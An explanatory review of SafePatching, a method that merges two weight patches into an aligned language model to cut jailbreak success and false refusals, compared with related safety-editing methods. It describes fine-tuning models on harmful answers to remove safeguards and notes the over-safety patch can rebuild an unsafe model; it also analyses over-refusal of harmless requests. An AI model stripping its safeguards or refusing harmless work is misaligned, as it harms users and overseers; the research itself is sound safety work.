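# SafePatching: merging two safety patches into an already aligned language model

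## What SafePatching is and what problem it addresses

SafePatching is a method for repairing the safety behaviour of a large language model that has already been through safety training. Weixiang Zhao, Bing Qin, Ting Liu and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology, with co-authors in Singapore, published it in 2024. The method uses a collection of harmful material to produce two sets of changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes. One set makes the model less likely to give harmful answers, and the other makes it less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The method then removes some of the changes from each set and adds the rest to the original model, which stays the same size and runs as before.

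Researchers call a chat model "aligned" when it has been trained to help with ordinary requests and refuse dangerous ones. But people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that draw a harmful answer from a model that would refuse the plain question, and aligned models also refuse some harmless requests. The Harbin team calls fixing these faults in an already aligned model "post safety alignment". The model being fixed is the "backbone".

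Major new versions of a model are costly and infrequent, as Arif, Chen and colleagues point out in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, and known safety gaps stay open in the meantime. Their own patch leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts a short learned prefix in front of every input, which adds about 0.003% to the parameters of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Other work addresses the damage customers can do to a model's safety training when they train it further for their own purposes. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) and *Safety at One Shot* (2026) both aim to restore that training, the latter with a single example. SafePatching instead tries to improve the model as its developer released it.

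### Three goals that pull against each other

The first goal is more safety. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that draw a harmful answer.

The second is fewer false refusals. The team's example is the question "How can I kill a Python process". Python is a programming language, and killing a process means stopping a running program, so the question is harmless. A model that reacts to the word "kill" refuses anyway. The team call this fault over-safety; other researchers call it over-refusal. XSTest, a widely used set of 250 safe prompts, includes similar questions about making one's wife explode with laughter and building a weapon in Minecraft.

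The third goal is to keep utility unchanged, meaning the model's performance on ordinary tasks such as knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and conversation. Utility and over-safety both concern harmless requests, but over-safety tests use requests worded to seem harmful, while utility tests measure whether the model can do the task at all. For example, a model can score well on a mathematics exam and still refuse to explain how to kill a computer process.

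It is hard to change a model's safety, its false refusals or its utility without affecting the other two. The crudest way to make a model safer is to make it readier to refuse in general, but then it also refuses more harmless requests. Making it less ready to refuse leads it to comply with more harmful ones. In the second version of the SafePatching paper, adding only the patch against over-safety to Llama 2 cut false refusals to zero but raised the attack success rate from 24% to 81%. Utility is also at risk because the weights that produce refusals also produce arithmetic and grammar, so an edit meant for one can disturb the others.

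### Training, unlearning and adding up weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt *x* with an answer *y*. The loss

L(θ) = −log p(*y* | *x*; θ)

is large when the model with weights θ gives that answer a low probability. The gradient ∇L records, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent, the standard way to train, takes small steps against the gradient:

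θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η sets the size of the step. The answer *y* becomes more likely. Gradient ascent flips the sign,

θ ← θ + η∇L(θ)

and the answer becomes less likely. This is the basic form of machine unlearning, which tries to make a model lose something it has learned. With harmful answers as the examples, descent teaches the model to give them and ascent teaches it to stop. Ascent has an awkward property, though. The loss has a floor at zero and no ceiling, so nothing in the procedure tells it when to stop, and a long enough run ruins the model's language along with its harmful answers.

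Whichever direction the training took, one can subtract the old weights from the new ones:

δ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(backbone)

These differences are the delta parameters, δ. In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues showed that adding λδ to a model, where λ is a scaling factor, strengthens whatever the fine-tuning taught, while subtracting λδ weakens it. They named this practice task arithmetic. Summing weight differences generally doesn't produce a working model when the networks are unrelated. It is more likely to work when they share a training history, according to earlier research reviewed in *Safety Arithmetic* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024).

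SafePatching derives two patches, both sets of delta parameters, from the same harmful data. It uses gradient ascent for the safety patch and gradient descent for the over-safety patch.

### What earlier remedies gain and lose

The least invasive remedy is a filter, a separate classifier that reads each prompt and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The model does not change, so its abilities stay intact on the prompts that get through. But a filter can only add to the model's refusals, so it does not help the programmer with the stuck Python process.

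Unlearning changes the model's weights. The unlearning methods that the Harbin team compares with its own run gradient ascent on harmful answers, and to protect utility they add a penalty that keeps the model's output on general text close to the backbone's. One variant also trains the model to respond to harmful prompts with random, unrelated answers. The team argues that these methods improve safety but cause false refusals and weaken conversational ability. Most of the same researchers examined this problem in a separate article, submitted in October 2024. *The gains do not make up for the losses* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evaluated unlearning as a way to align models and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

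A third family changes decoding, the step in which the model chooses its next token (a word or piece of a word) from a list of probabilities. ROSE finds which tokens the model would favour under a prompt that invites bad behaviour, and makes them less likely. SafeDecoding raises the probability of tokens that belong to safety disclaimers. Self-Contrastive Decoding instead reduces false refusals, by comparing the model's probabilities with and without a safety reminder in the prompt. Each method therefore mainly reduces either harmful responses or false refusals. Contrasting two sets of probabilities also requires running the model twice for every token, which a change to the weights avoids.

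Activation steering changes the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. Researchers find a direction in those numbers that is associated with refusing, then push the model along that direction or remove it. According to *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same Harbin group, pushing with the same strength on every input protects the model less well than it could and increases false refusals. AdaSteer sets the strength separately for each input.

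SafePatching concludes from its comparisons that none of the earlier methods balances safety and over-safety, and that improving one "inevitably" makes the other considerably worse. "Inevitably" is a strong claim to base on a handful of methods tested on four small models, and a rival method had already produced a counterexample.

### Safety Arithmetic and the claim to be first

The team say they are the first to study all three goals together. The obvious challenge to this claim is Safety Arithmetic, by researchers in Singapore and at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, which also reports safety, over-safety and utility side by side.

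Hazra and colleagues' method has two steps. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful questions with harmful answers and take the difference from the original, which they call the harm vector. They keep the 10% of its entries with the largest magnitude, set the rest to zero, multiply the result by a factor between 2 and 3, and subtract it from the target model. On AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions, Llama 2 originally gave harmful answers 19.8% of the time. Subtracting the full harm vector raised this to 21.7%, while subtracting only the largest entries lowered it to 12.9%.

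The second step is a form of activation steering. The researchers take about 30 harmful questions and pair each with a safe and an unsafe answer. They record the model's internal states for both and extract the main direction in which the states differ. As the model runs, they add a small multiple of that direction at every layer, then rescale the state to its length before the addition. They call the whole procedure training-free, which is true of the target model but not of the copy that supplies the harm vector.

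| Model | Harmful answers on AdvBench | False refusals on XSTest | Ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% → 6.2% | 17.8% → 8.7% | general knowledge (MMLU): 46.9% → 45.6% |
| Mistral | 61.0% → 24.2% | 5.2% → 5.7% | general knowledge (MMLU): 62.0% → 60.1% |
| WizardMath | 79.6% → 37.7% | 6.1% → 2.6% | mathematics (GSM8K): 82.0% → 81.0% |
| LlamaMath | 56.7% → 15.6% | 10.4% → 7.4% | mathematics (GSM8K): 25.6% → 24.7% |
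| EvolCodeAlpaca | 92.2% → 51.5% | 7.4% → 5.7% | programming (HumanEval): 29% → 27% |

*Results before and after Safety Arithmetic, from Hazra and colleagues.*

Both kinds of error fell on four of the five models, which the Harbin team say earlier methods can't achieve. Hazra and colleagues report no loss of utility, but every ordinary-task score in their comparison dropped by one or two points except on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, where both models they tried improved.

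SafePatching's claim to be first holds against Safety Arithmetic, since SafePatching appeared on 22 May 2024 and Safety Arithmetic on 17 June. Hazra and colleagues also cite the SafePatching preprint when they describe the imbalances in current safety training. The Harbin team's second version, issued in December, neither cites Safety Arithmetic nor tests against it, although it includes RESTA, an earlier task-arithmetic method that shares an author with Safety Arithmetic. This is a gap in the comparison, because no other method is closer to SafePatching in both technique and aims. Readers can't fill it by comparing the published numbers, because the two teams' results differ even for what appears to be the same unmodified Llama 2 model. Hazra and colleagues report 17.8% false refusals on XSTest and the Harbin team report 8%, probably because they used different prompting and scoring.

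SafePatching has a component built specifically to reduce false refusals, whereas in Safety Arithmetic the reduction is a by-product. Oddly, the two methods apply nearly the same vector in opposite directions. Safety Arithmetic's harm vector and SafePatching's over-safety patch both capture what changes when a model trains on harmful answers. Hazra and colleagues subtract the harm vector in Safety Arithmetic and see fewer false refusals on most models. SafePatching adds its patch, at reduced strength, also to reduce false refusals. The steering step in Safety Arithmetic may explain its result, but Hazra and colleagues measured over-safety only for the two steps combined, so this remains uncertain.

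### Publication history

The first version of the SafePatching paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 22 May 2024 as *Towards Comprehensive and Efficient Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*. It had seven authors, with Weixiang Zhao first and Tat-Seng Chua last. The second version, posted on 17 December 2024, added Ting Liu as an author and dropped "and Efficient" from the title.

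The experiments also differ between the two versions, so their results are hard to compare. The second version simulates repairing a model after an attack. The team runs four published jailbreak methods against each backbone, collects 500 harmful prompts that got past the model's safeguards, and trains the patches on those. The backbones are chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, none with more than about eight billion parameters.

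The paper does not seem to have passed peer review. The lead author's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, *Weixiang Zhao*, listed it only as a preprint in October 2025, alongside several later papers by the same group that had reached conferences. Zhao's page in the ACL Anthology, which archives the main language technology conferences, did not include it in March 2026. A later survey, *Recent advances in attack and defense approaches of large language models*, also cites the arXiv version. Hazra and colleagues released their code, but there appears to be no public code for SafePatching, so anyone who wants to check its results has to rebuild the method from the description.

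### The two stages

SafePatching has two stages. In the first, patch derivation, it trains two copies of the backbone on the same harmful data, one by gradient ascent and one by gradient descent. Subtracting the backbone's weights from each copy gives the safety patch and the over-safety patch, respectively.

The second stage is controllable patching. If the two patches were added whole, they would interfere with each other and with the backbone's other abilities. SafePatching therefore keeps a random 30% of each patch's entries and selects from these the ones that matter a great deal to one patch but not to the other. It then scales the two selections separately and adds them to the backbone.

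## How the two patches are trained on the same harmful data

SafePatching trains only on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. In the second version of the paper, these are the 500 successful jailbreaks. The first version mainly uses BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers sorted into 14 kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues sampled up to 100 examples of each kind, 1,385 in all. For a separate jailbreak test in the first version, they collected 1,381 questions that a single attack had got past the model.

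The training data contains no harmless requests, even though one of the patches is meant to stop the model refusing them. The team left them out because examples of over-safety are scarce and labelling more costs money. Later researchers have sometimes missed this. For example, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProSafePrune*, wrongly list SafePatching among the methods that retrain a model on harmless prompts containing alarming words.

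### Two losses and two subtractions

The safety patch comes from minimising

L_GA = (1/|D_h|) Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎, θ)

and the over-safety patch from minimising the same expression with a minus sign:

L_GD = −(1/|D_h|) Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎, θ)

D_h is the set of harmful examples, and |D_h| is their number. Each example has a question x and an answer y. The i-th token of the answer is yᵢ, the tokens before it are y₍<ᵢ₎, and p is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to yᵢ given x and y₍<ᵢ₎. The inner sum adds the logarithms of these probabilities for one answer, and the outer sum runs over all the examples.

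L_GD is the ordinary training loss, so minimising it is gradient descent, and minimising L_GA is gradient ascent. Subtracting the backbone's weights θ from the new weights of each run, θ_GA and θ_GD, gives the patches:

P_SE = θ_GA − θ  (the safety patch, SE for "safety enhancement")

P_OSM = θ_GD − θ  (the over-safety patch, OSM for "over-safety mitigation")

SafePatching tries to reduce false refusals by training a model to give harmful answers. The team argues that a model without safety training answers almost anything, so it almost never refuses a harmless question. Earlier research had found that training an aligned model on harmful answers removes its safeguards, and the team expects the false refusals to disappear with them. That is plausible, but such a model answers the programmer's question because it would answer nearly any question, not because it has learned to tell killing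 a process from killing a person.

### Why the patches start out as opposites

The two losses are exact opposites, so it is puzzling that adding both patches could do more than adding a smaller amount of one. The following derivation is not from the paper.

Let g be the gradient of L_GD at the backbone's weights, computed on one batch of examples. Suppose each copy of the model takes a single plain gradient step on that batch, with step size η_a for ascent and η_d for descent. Then

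P_SE = η_a g  and  P_OSM = −η_d g

SafePatching multiplies the patches by scale weights α and β before adding them, which gives

αP_SE + βP_OSM = (αη_a − βη_d) g

The bracket is a single number. Whatever α and β are, the backbone moves forwards or backwards along one line.

In a toy model with two weights, each weight w controls the probability p of one harmful answer through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The first answer starts at a probability of 50% and the second at 10%. The gradient for each weight is proportional to 1 − p, and with a suitable step size, one step changes the weight by exactly 1 − p. The safety patch is then (−0.5, −0.9) and the over-safety patch is (0.5, 0.9). With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the values that the first version uses, the weighted sum is (−0.2, −0.36), which is 40% of the safety patch.

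The symmetry breaks at the second step because the two copies now have different weights and so different gradients. In the toy model, the safety patch becomes (−1.12, −1.86) and the over-safety patch becomes (0.88, 1.69). They still point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.998, where −1 would mean exactly opposite.

Real training takes many more steps, and the differences between the two runs accumulate. The runs may see the examples in a different order. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, the usual choice for language models, also rescale each weight's step according to that weight's past gradients. Adam's first step would still give mirror images, but after that the two copies have different gradient histories, so Adam rescales their steps differently. In the first version, the team also used different step sizes and training lengths for the two runs.

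Only measurement can therefore show how far the finished patches are from exact opposites. The paper doesn't report their similarity, though a cosine would have taken little computation. Indirect evidence suggests that much of the opposition remains. One competing method in the paper's first version trains a model on harmful answers by ordinary gradient descent and subtracts the resulting weight change. On Llama 2, this cut harmful answers on AdvBench from 31.73% to 1.54% and raised false refusals on XSTest from 8% to 68%. Adding the safety patch alone produces larger changes in the same directions. The result also makes it more likely that the steering step in Safety Arithmetic, rather than the subtraction of the harm vector, reduced false refusals there.

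Later work on unlearning relies on the same near-equivalence. In *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model by descent to memorise the unwanted material, then move the original weights the opposite way. On a standard unlearning test with Llama 2, their method scored better on forgetting than gradient ascent at most of the strengths they tried. When they combined ascent and descent each with training on material the model should keep, ascent consistently took the model further from its starting point. So the two runs may differ more in how far they move the model than in direction. *Safety at One Shot* describes the main directions of the gradient from a refusal example as nearly opposite to those of harmful gradients, though that gradient comes from teaching refusals, not from ascent.

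The second version of the paper notes that the patches' effects may cancel out when a large share of their entries is kept. Any gain SafePatching has over a single scaled patch has to come from the ways in which the two patches are not opposites, or from the selection of entries before merging.

### What each patch does alone

Both versions report what happens when only one patch goes into Llama-2-7B-Chat, the chat version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters.

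| Patch added | Harmful answers, first version | False refusals, first version | Attack success, second version | False refusals, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.73% | 8% | 24% | 8% |
| Safety patch | 0% | 98.40% | 11.25% | 10.67% |
| Over-safety patch | 87.69% | 0% | 81% | 0% |

*Single-patch results from Zhao and colleagues. The first version's harmful answers are responses to plain harmful instructions from AdvBench; the second version's attack success is for jailbreak prompts that the paper classes as "seen". False refusals are on XSTest.*

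The over-safety patch behaves much the same in both versions, but the safety patch changes considerably. In the first version, the safety patch produced a model that refused nearly every harmless question on XSTest and 97.5% of those on a second set, OKTest. The team counts this as achieving the patch's goal, but a model that refuses almost everything is only trivially safe. In the second version, the same loss on the same backbone barely changed the false refusal rate and only about halved the attack success rate.

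The first version's model had become extremely ready to refuse, but it could still do the tasks it was tested on. Its average over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell only from 40.35 to 39.27, and its conversation score on MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10, fell from 6.01 to 5.31.

Several things changed between the versions, including the source and number of the examples and the number of training steps, so the contrast can't be traced to any one of them. Still, the loss alone doesn't determine the safety patch. Small training choices can decide whether the patch corrects the model mildly or makes it refuse almost everything. They also affect what the over-safety patch has to do. In the first version, it has to undo many false refusals that the safety patch created. In the second, there are far fewer to undo, and most were already in the backbone.

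### Why gradient ascent has to stop early

The number of steps matters so much because ascent does not slow down as it succeeds. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a simple classifier. As in the toy model above, each example's push on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the answer in the example. Descent drives p towards 1, so the push fades, whereas ascent drives p towards 0, so the push approaches its full strength and stays there. The distance from the original model can then grow in proportion to the number of steps.

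Zhang and colleagues saw this in a model that had learned the biographies of 200 invented authors. When they used gradient ascent to make it forget 5% of them, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, while the model's general ability fell to zero and its output turned to gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that weights and gradients can grow without bound under gradient ascent. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) excludes plain gradient ascent from its comparison of 14 unlearning methods because the model degenerated into noise within tens of steps.

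The second version of SafePatching strictly limits the number of ascent steps to keep the model from producing blank space instead of words. The limit for Llama 2 is 62 steps, while the rival unlearning methods could take up to 200. The first version made one pass through its 1,385 examples in batches of 32, or about 43 steps. Step counts from different experiments are not strictly comparable because the step sizes differ, but both 62 and 43 fall in the range where *Crossing the Margin Cliff* found collapse. The first version's 98.40% shows that a model can also become useless for many harmless requests well before its language breaks down.

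A cap stops the process from outside. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the loss so that the push weakens by itself. If r is the probability of the unwanted answer divided by its probability under the original model, their loss for one example is

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is now a setting of this loss and not SafePatching's scale weight. Its gradient is the ascent gradient multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 1 this factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the answer's probability has fallen to a tenth, and 0.002 once it has fallen to a thousandth. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model then drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly.

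In the first version, the Harbin team tested this gentler loss as a rival method. It reduced harmful answers on AdvBench only from 31.73% to 26.73%, though it hardly raised false refusals. The team did not report using it to make a safety patch, which would have been a natural thing to test.

### The model without safeguards

To make the over-safety patch, a developer has to create a copy of the model that answers most harmful requests. The patch is the difference between that copy and the backbone, so anyone who has both files can add them together to rebuild the unsafe copy. The discussion of possible harms in the paper's first version mentions misuse of language models in general but not this risk.

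The risk depends on who can get the backbone's weights. If they are public, as with Llama 2, attackers can remove the safeguards themselves, and the patch saves them some work. If they are secret, the patch is useless without them, but a leaked copy of the fully trained model would be dangerous by itself. Either way, a developer using SafePatching would need to guard or delete the intermediate files.

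The damage is easy to reverse. In *Safety at One Shot*, 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of a Llama 3.1 model from 1.5% to 95.5%. Training the model for ten passes on a single example, a refusal to explain how to get around security checks, lowered the rate to zero. The same training lowered the rate from 98.5% to 16.4% for a Mistral model and from 98.8% to 10.0% for a Qwen model, both slightly below their rates before the harmful training. The results were similar after 500 or 1,000 harmful examples.

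This raises the question of whether a safety patch needs gradient ascent, since ordinary training on a refusal has a natural stopping point. The experiment can't settle the question, because it restored lost safety instead of closing gaps in the original model. It also tested ordinary tasks but didn't check for false refusals on a set such as XSTest. A related procedure in the same work, which adds the safety direction directly to the weights, caused over-refusal when the correction was too strong.

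ProSafePrune reduces false refusals without first making an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues give a model harmful instructions, harmless ones, and ones that only sound harmful, and record its internal activity. They find directions in this activity that the harmful-sounding instructions share with the harmful ones but not with the harmless ones, and remove those directions from the weight matrices of selected layers. On Llama 2, this raised the share of XSTest questions answered from 66.0% to 88.8%, while the refusal rate on harmful AdvBench instructions fell only from 100% to 98.5%.

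Chen and colleagues also tried removing the harmful directions without checking whether the alarming but harmless instructions used them. The model then answered even more harmless requests, but its refusal rate on AdvBench dropped to 79.5%. The over-safety patch is cruder in the same way, because its training data doesn't distinguish harmful requests from ones that only sound harmful. ProSafePrune gets that information from alarming but harmless examples, which SafePatching was designed to do without.

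## How the patches are thinned, separated and merged

SafePatching does no more training once both patches exist. The second stage selects which patch entries to add to the backbone and sets how strongly to add them.

### Random thinning

Zhao and colleagues took the first step from DARE, a method that Le Yu and colleagues published in 2023. Fine-tuning changes almost every weight slightly. DARE throws away a random share of these changes and enlarges the rest to make up for the loss, and the model still does the task it was fine-tuned for about as well. SafePatching keeps each entry with a probability of p = 0.3, the retention rate, and divides what it keeps by p. For an entry of size δ, the average result is

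0.3 × (δ / 0.3) + 0.7 × 0 = δ

Each weight therefore changes either too much or not at all. But each output of a layer sums the effects of thousands of weights, so the errors largely cancel out.

Thinning is meant to protect utility. If both patches are thinned independently, about 49% of the backbone's weights (0.7 × 0.7) stay unchanged.

### Ranking the entries

Random thinning takes no account of what an entry does, so SafePatching also ranks the entries of each patch by importance. It uses the SNIP score, which Namhoon Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a way to find weights that a network can do without:

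S(W) = average over D_h of |W × ∂L/∂W|

Here L is the loss on a harmful answer, computed with the copy of the model that produced the patch. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01. Taking the absolute value before averaging lets a weight score highly even if it raises the loss on one example and lowers it on another.

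The scoring follows Boyi Wei and colleagues, who applied SNIP to safety in 2024. They also used set differences to look for weights that matter for safety but not for ordinary tasks. SafePatching uses set differences to separate safety from over-safety.

The meaning of W in the scoring is unclear. In the first version of the paper, W is an entry of the patch in the main text but a weight of the backbone in the appendix. A large weight that hardly moved during training would rank low under the first definition and possibly high under the second.

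SafePatching takes the top 3% of the safety patch, I_SE, and the top 2% of the over-safety patch, I_OSM. The printed formula for the difference set is

I = I_SE − I_OSM

which gives the positions that rank among the most important for safety but not for over-safety. The formula runs in one direction only. The over-safety patch needs the reverse, I_OSM − I_SE, and the team probably used it, because they plot a separate difference set for each patch. Without public code, anyone rebuilding the method has to guess.

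The equations put the random thinning before the ranking, but the final patches always contain their difference-set entries. A random draw from the other entries then brings each patch up to 30%. The last step adds the two thinned patches to the backbone:

θ_new = θ + (α × safety patch + β × over-safety patch) / p

### An example with 1,000 weights

In a model with 1,000 weights, the top 3% of the safety patch is 30 entries and the top 2% of the over-safety patch is 20. If 8 positions are on both lists, the safety patch's difference set has 22 entries and the over-safety patch's has 12. Each patch needs 300 entries, so SafePatching draws another 278 at random for the safety patch and 288 for the over-safety patch. If neither draw can take a position reserved for the other patch, both choose from the remaining 966, and the two draws will share about 278 × 288 / 966 ≈ 83 positions.

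Two random selections of 300 weights from 1,000 would share about 90. Ranking keeps only the top-ranked entries apart, which lowers the overlap to 83. The 8 positions on both lists, where a conflict matters most, can still enter both patches through the random draw. The paper's wording also allows a looser rule, under which one patch may draw positions reserved for the other, and the expected overlap is then about 90 again.

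Suppose every entry is +0.003 in the safety patch and −0.003 in the over-safety patch, with α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Which patch keeps the entry | Number of weights | Change to each weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety patch only | 217 | +0.010 |
| Over-safety patch only | 217 | −0.002 |
| Both | 83 | +0.008 |
| Neither | 483 | 0 |

*A worked example with invented entries and the second version's α and β for Llama 2.*

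The average change over all 1,000 weights is +0.0024, exactly what the weighted sum of the two complete patches would give.

Dividing the randomly drawn entries by 0.3 makes up for the ones that the draw leaves out. The 34 reserved entries always stay in, so they don't need this correction, but the division still makes them 3.3 times as large as they were after training. Averaged over many random draws, SafePatching is therefore very close to task arithmetic, the plain weighted sum of the patches, with extra strength on about 3% of the weights. The paper presents the division simply as following DARE.

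### Does keeping the patches apart help?

The first version of the paper compares SafePatching on Llama 2 with four general methods for merging models. Averaging gives both patches equal weight, and task arithmetic scales them. Fisher merging weights each model's values by their estimated importance. TIES drops the smallest changes and then resolves cases where the patches change a weight in opposite directions. All four also used random thinning.

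| Method | Harmful answers (AdvBench) | False refusals (XSTest) | Ordinary tasks, average | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 31.73% | 8% | 40.35 | 6.01 |
| Averaging | 48.27% | 0.40% | 40.17 | 6.19 |
| Task arithmetic | 44.42% | 2% | 40.46 | 6.19 |
| Fisher merging | 88.65% | 0% | 38.49 | 6.05 |
| TIES | 18.27% | 2.40% | 40.23 | 6.04 |
| SafePatching with the intersection set | 32.50% | 6% | 40.42 | 5.98 |
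| SafePatching without random thinning | 3.50% | 11.60% | 39.06 | 5.64 |
| SafePatching | 3.27% | 5.60% | 39.99 | 6.16 |

*Merging methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat in the first version, from Zhao and colleagues.*

SafePatching looks far better here, with 3.27% harmful answers against 44.42% for task arithmetic. But all four rival methods produced fewer false refusals than SafePatching, and three of them left the model more harmful than before. That would happen if the over-safety patch had overpowered the safety patch. The over-safety patch is probably much larger, because its training used a step size ten times as large and three passes through the data instead of one. Fisher merging gave almost the same result as the over-safety patch alone. SafePatching's own settings, α = 1 and β = 0.6, favour the safety patch, but the team does not report the scaling it used for task arithmetic. So some of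 the gap may come from how the patches were balanced rather than from the difference set.

In another experiment in the first version, the team varied the retention rate. At a rate of zero, only the difference-set entries went into the model. The average score on ordinary tasks was highest at this setting, but neither safety nor false refusals improved significantly, so most of the method's effect must depend on the random entries.

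That also weakens the test with the intersection set, in which the team added the entries that ranked highly for *both* patches and the model barely changed. They take this as evidence that the patches conflict in those places. But the difference set also had little effect by itself, and the team does not say whether the intersection variant included the random filling. If it did not, both tests may only show that a few percent of the entries are too few to change the model's behaviour.

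The evidence for random thinning is better. Without it, harmful answers stayed about the same, but false refusals doubled and the conversation score fell from 6.16 to 5.64. But keeping every entry presumably means dividing by 1 instead of 0.3, which would also remove the extra strength on the reserved entries, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

The second version offers a fairer comparison because the team tuned the rival merging methods. Task arithmetic cut the attack success rate on seen jailbreak prompts from 24% to 7.50%, and SafePatching cut it to 7.25%, so the large safety advantage reported in the first version was gone. SafePatching still had fewer false refusals on XSTest, 3.33% against 7.33%, a difference of about ten of the 250 prompts, but another table in the same version contradicts this result. The arithmetic above would predict that the two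 methods perform almost equally.

Plain averaging can fail badly with other kinds of patch too. Arif and colleagues trained two learned prefixes as patches, one against toxic language and one against gender bias. Llama 2 gave a toxic response to every test prompt without a patch and to 43% with the toxicity patch. With the average of the two patches, the rate returned to 100%. Training a single patch first on toxicity and then on bias, with some of the toxicity examples mixed back in, gave 58%. These patches don't change the model's weights, so the failure doesn't carry over directly to SafePatching. But the results suggest that the Harbin team could have tried training for the second goal on top of the first instead of merging two finished patches.

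### Setting the strength of each patch

In the second version, the retention rate and the 3% and 2% cut-offs are the same for all four backbones, and only α and β vary.

| Backbone | α (safety patch) | β (over-safety patch) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mistral | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma | 0.01 | 0.5 |

*Scale weights in the second version, from Zhao and colleagues.*

The team merges Gemma's safety patch at a hundredth of the strength used for the other models, but merges its over-safety patch at a higher strength than theirs, and does not explain why. Gradient ascent may have moved Gemma's weights much further, so that a tiny fraction of the safety patch was enough, or the safety patch may do very little on Gemma. The sizes of the patches would help to show which explanation is right.

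The values also vary for the same backbone. For Llama 2, β was 0.6 in the first version's main test, 1 in its jailbreak test and 0.2 in the second version. Large values of α or β broke Gemma and Mistral completely. A developer would therefore have to search for suitable values for each new model, and perhaps for each new set of harmful data. Although SafePatching trains only on harmful data, choosing β also requires harmless requests that sound dangerous, to measure false refusals.

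Results can depend heavily on one scale factor, as Li and colleagues showed in their 2026 work on TRACE, a method for restoring safety after customers have fine-tuned a model. They tested RESTA, which adds a single safety patch at an adjustable strength, on one customer's model trained on harmful data and another's trained to summarise conversations. No strength worked well for both models. Increasing it raised the first model's safety rate from 10.5% to 74.4% but lowered the second model's accuracy at its task from 50.4% to 6.3%.

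Li and colleagues made a better patch and kept the merging simple. They alternate between two steps. First they train the model a little on harmful and ordinary data, as a customer might. Then they train a patch that makes the damaged model refuse harmful questions while still doing the ordinary tasks. Simply adding this patch gave 99.7% safety and 50.4% accuracy. Using the same patch in RESTA improved RESTA's best result to 97.8% safety and 46.3% accuracy.

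SafePatching's training includes no ordinary tasks, so the merging has to protect the model's performance on them. TRACE suggests that this protection is easier to build into the patch, but doing so requires the extra data that the Harbin team wanted to avoid. However, Li and colleagues measured accuracy on summaries, database queries and mathematics, not false refusals, and they leave finer judgements about what is safe to future work.

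### Where safety sits in the weights

The difference set can only work if some weights matter for safety and others for over-safety. As evidence of this, Zhao and colleagues map the difference-set entries in Llama 2. The over-safety entries are mostly in the lower layers and in the attention parts, which relate each token to the ones before it. The safety entries are mainly in the middle layers and in the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. They connect this pattern to an earlier theory that false refusals happen because the model pays too much attention to alarming words.

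The map is weaker evidence than it looks because it shows only the difference sets, leaving out every position that ranked highly for both patches. The scores behind it also come only from harmful questions and answers, so the "over-safety" entries were found without using any harmless requests that the model wrongly refused.

Other researchers have found that safety depends on a small part of the model. They mostly study neurons, each of which computes one internal number from a whole row of weights. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that the neurons that consistently matter for handling harmful queries make up less than 1% of the model. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process both images and text,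 switching off the identified safety neurons damaged safety far more than switching off random ones. *NLSR* (2025) restores the safety of fine-tuned models by transplanting selected neurons from a safer reference model, without further training.

But *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) traces over 90% of the effect on safety to about 5% of neurons, and finds that these overlap heavily with the neurons responsible for helpfulness. It also tested Wei and colleagues' method, the source of SafePatching's scoring, and found that the neurons chosen by that method had little effect. The test used whole neurons, while SafePatching selects single weights, so the result casts doubt on the scoring but does not refute it.

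Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions in the weights that belong to safety alone. They first found the main directions in which the weights changed between a base model and its aligned version. Then they fine-tuned the aligned model separately on mathematics and on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. This preserved more of both the mathematical skill and the harmfulness than keeping random directions did. Next they trained on a mixture, with one harmful example for every four in mathematics, and removed the main directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness fell no faster than when they removed random directions, and mathematical skill fell more. Results were similar across five Llama and Qwen models.

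This is a serious problem for methods that filter updates by direction. It applies less directly to SafePatching, which selects individual weights rather than directions that combine many of them. Ponkshe and colleagues also tried to separate safety from usefulness, whereas the difference set separates safety from over-safety. Still, their result makes it risky to assume that a weight ranked highly for safety affects nothing else.

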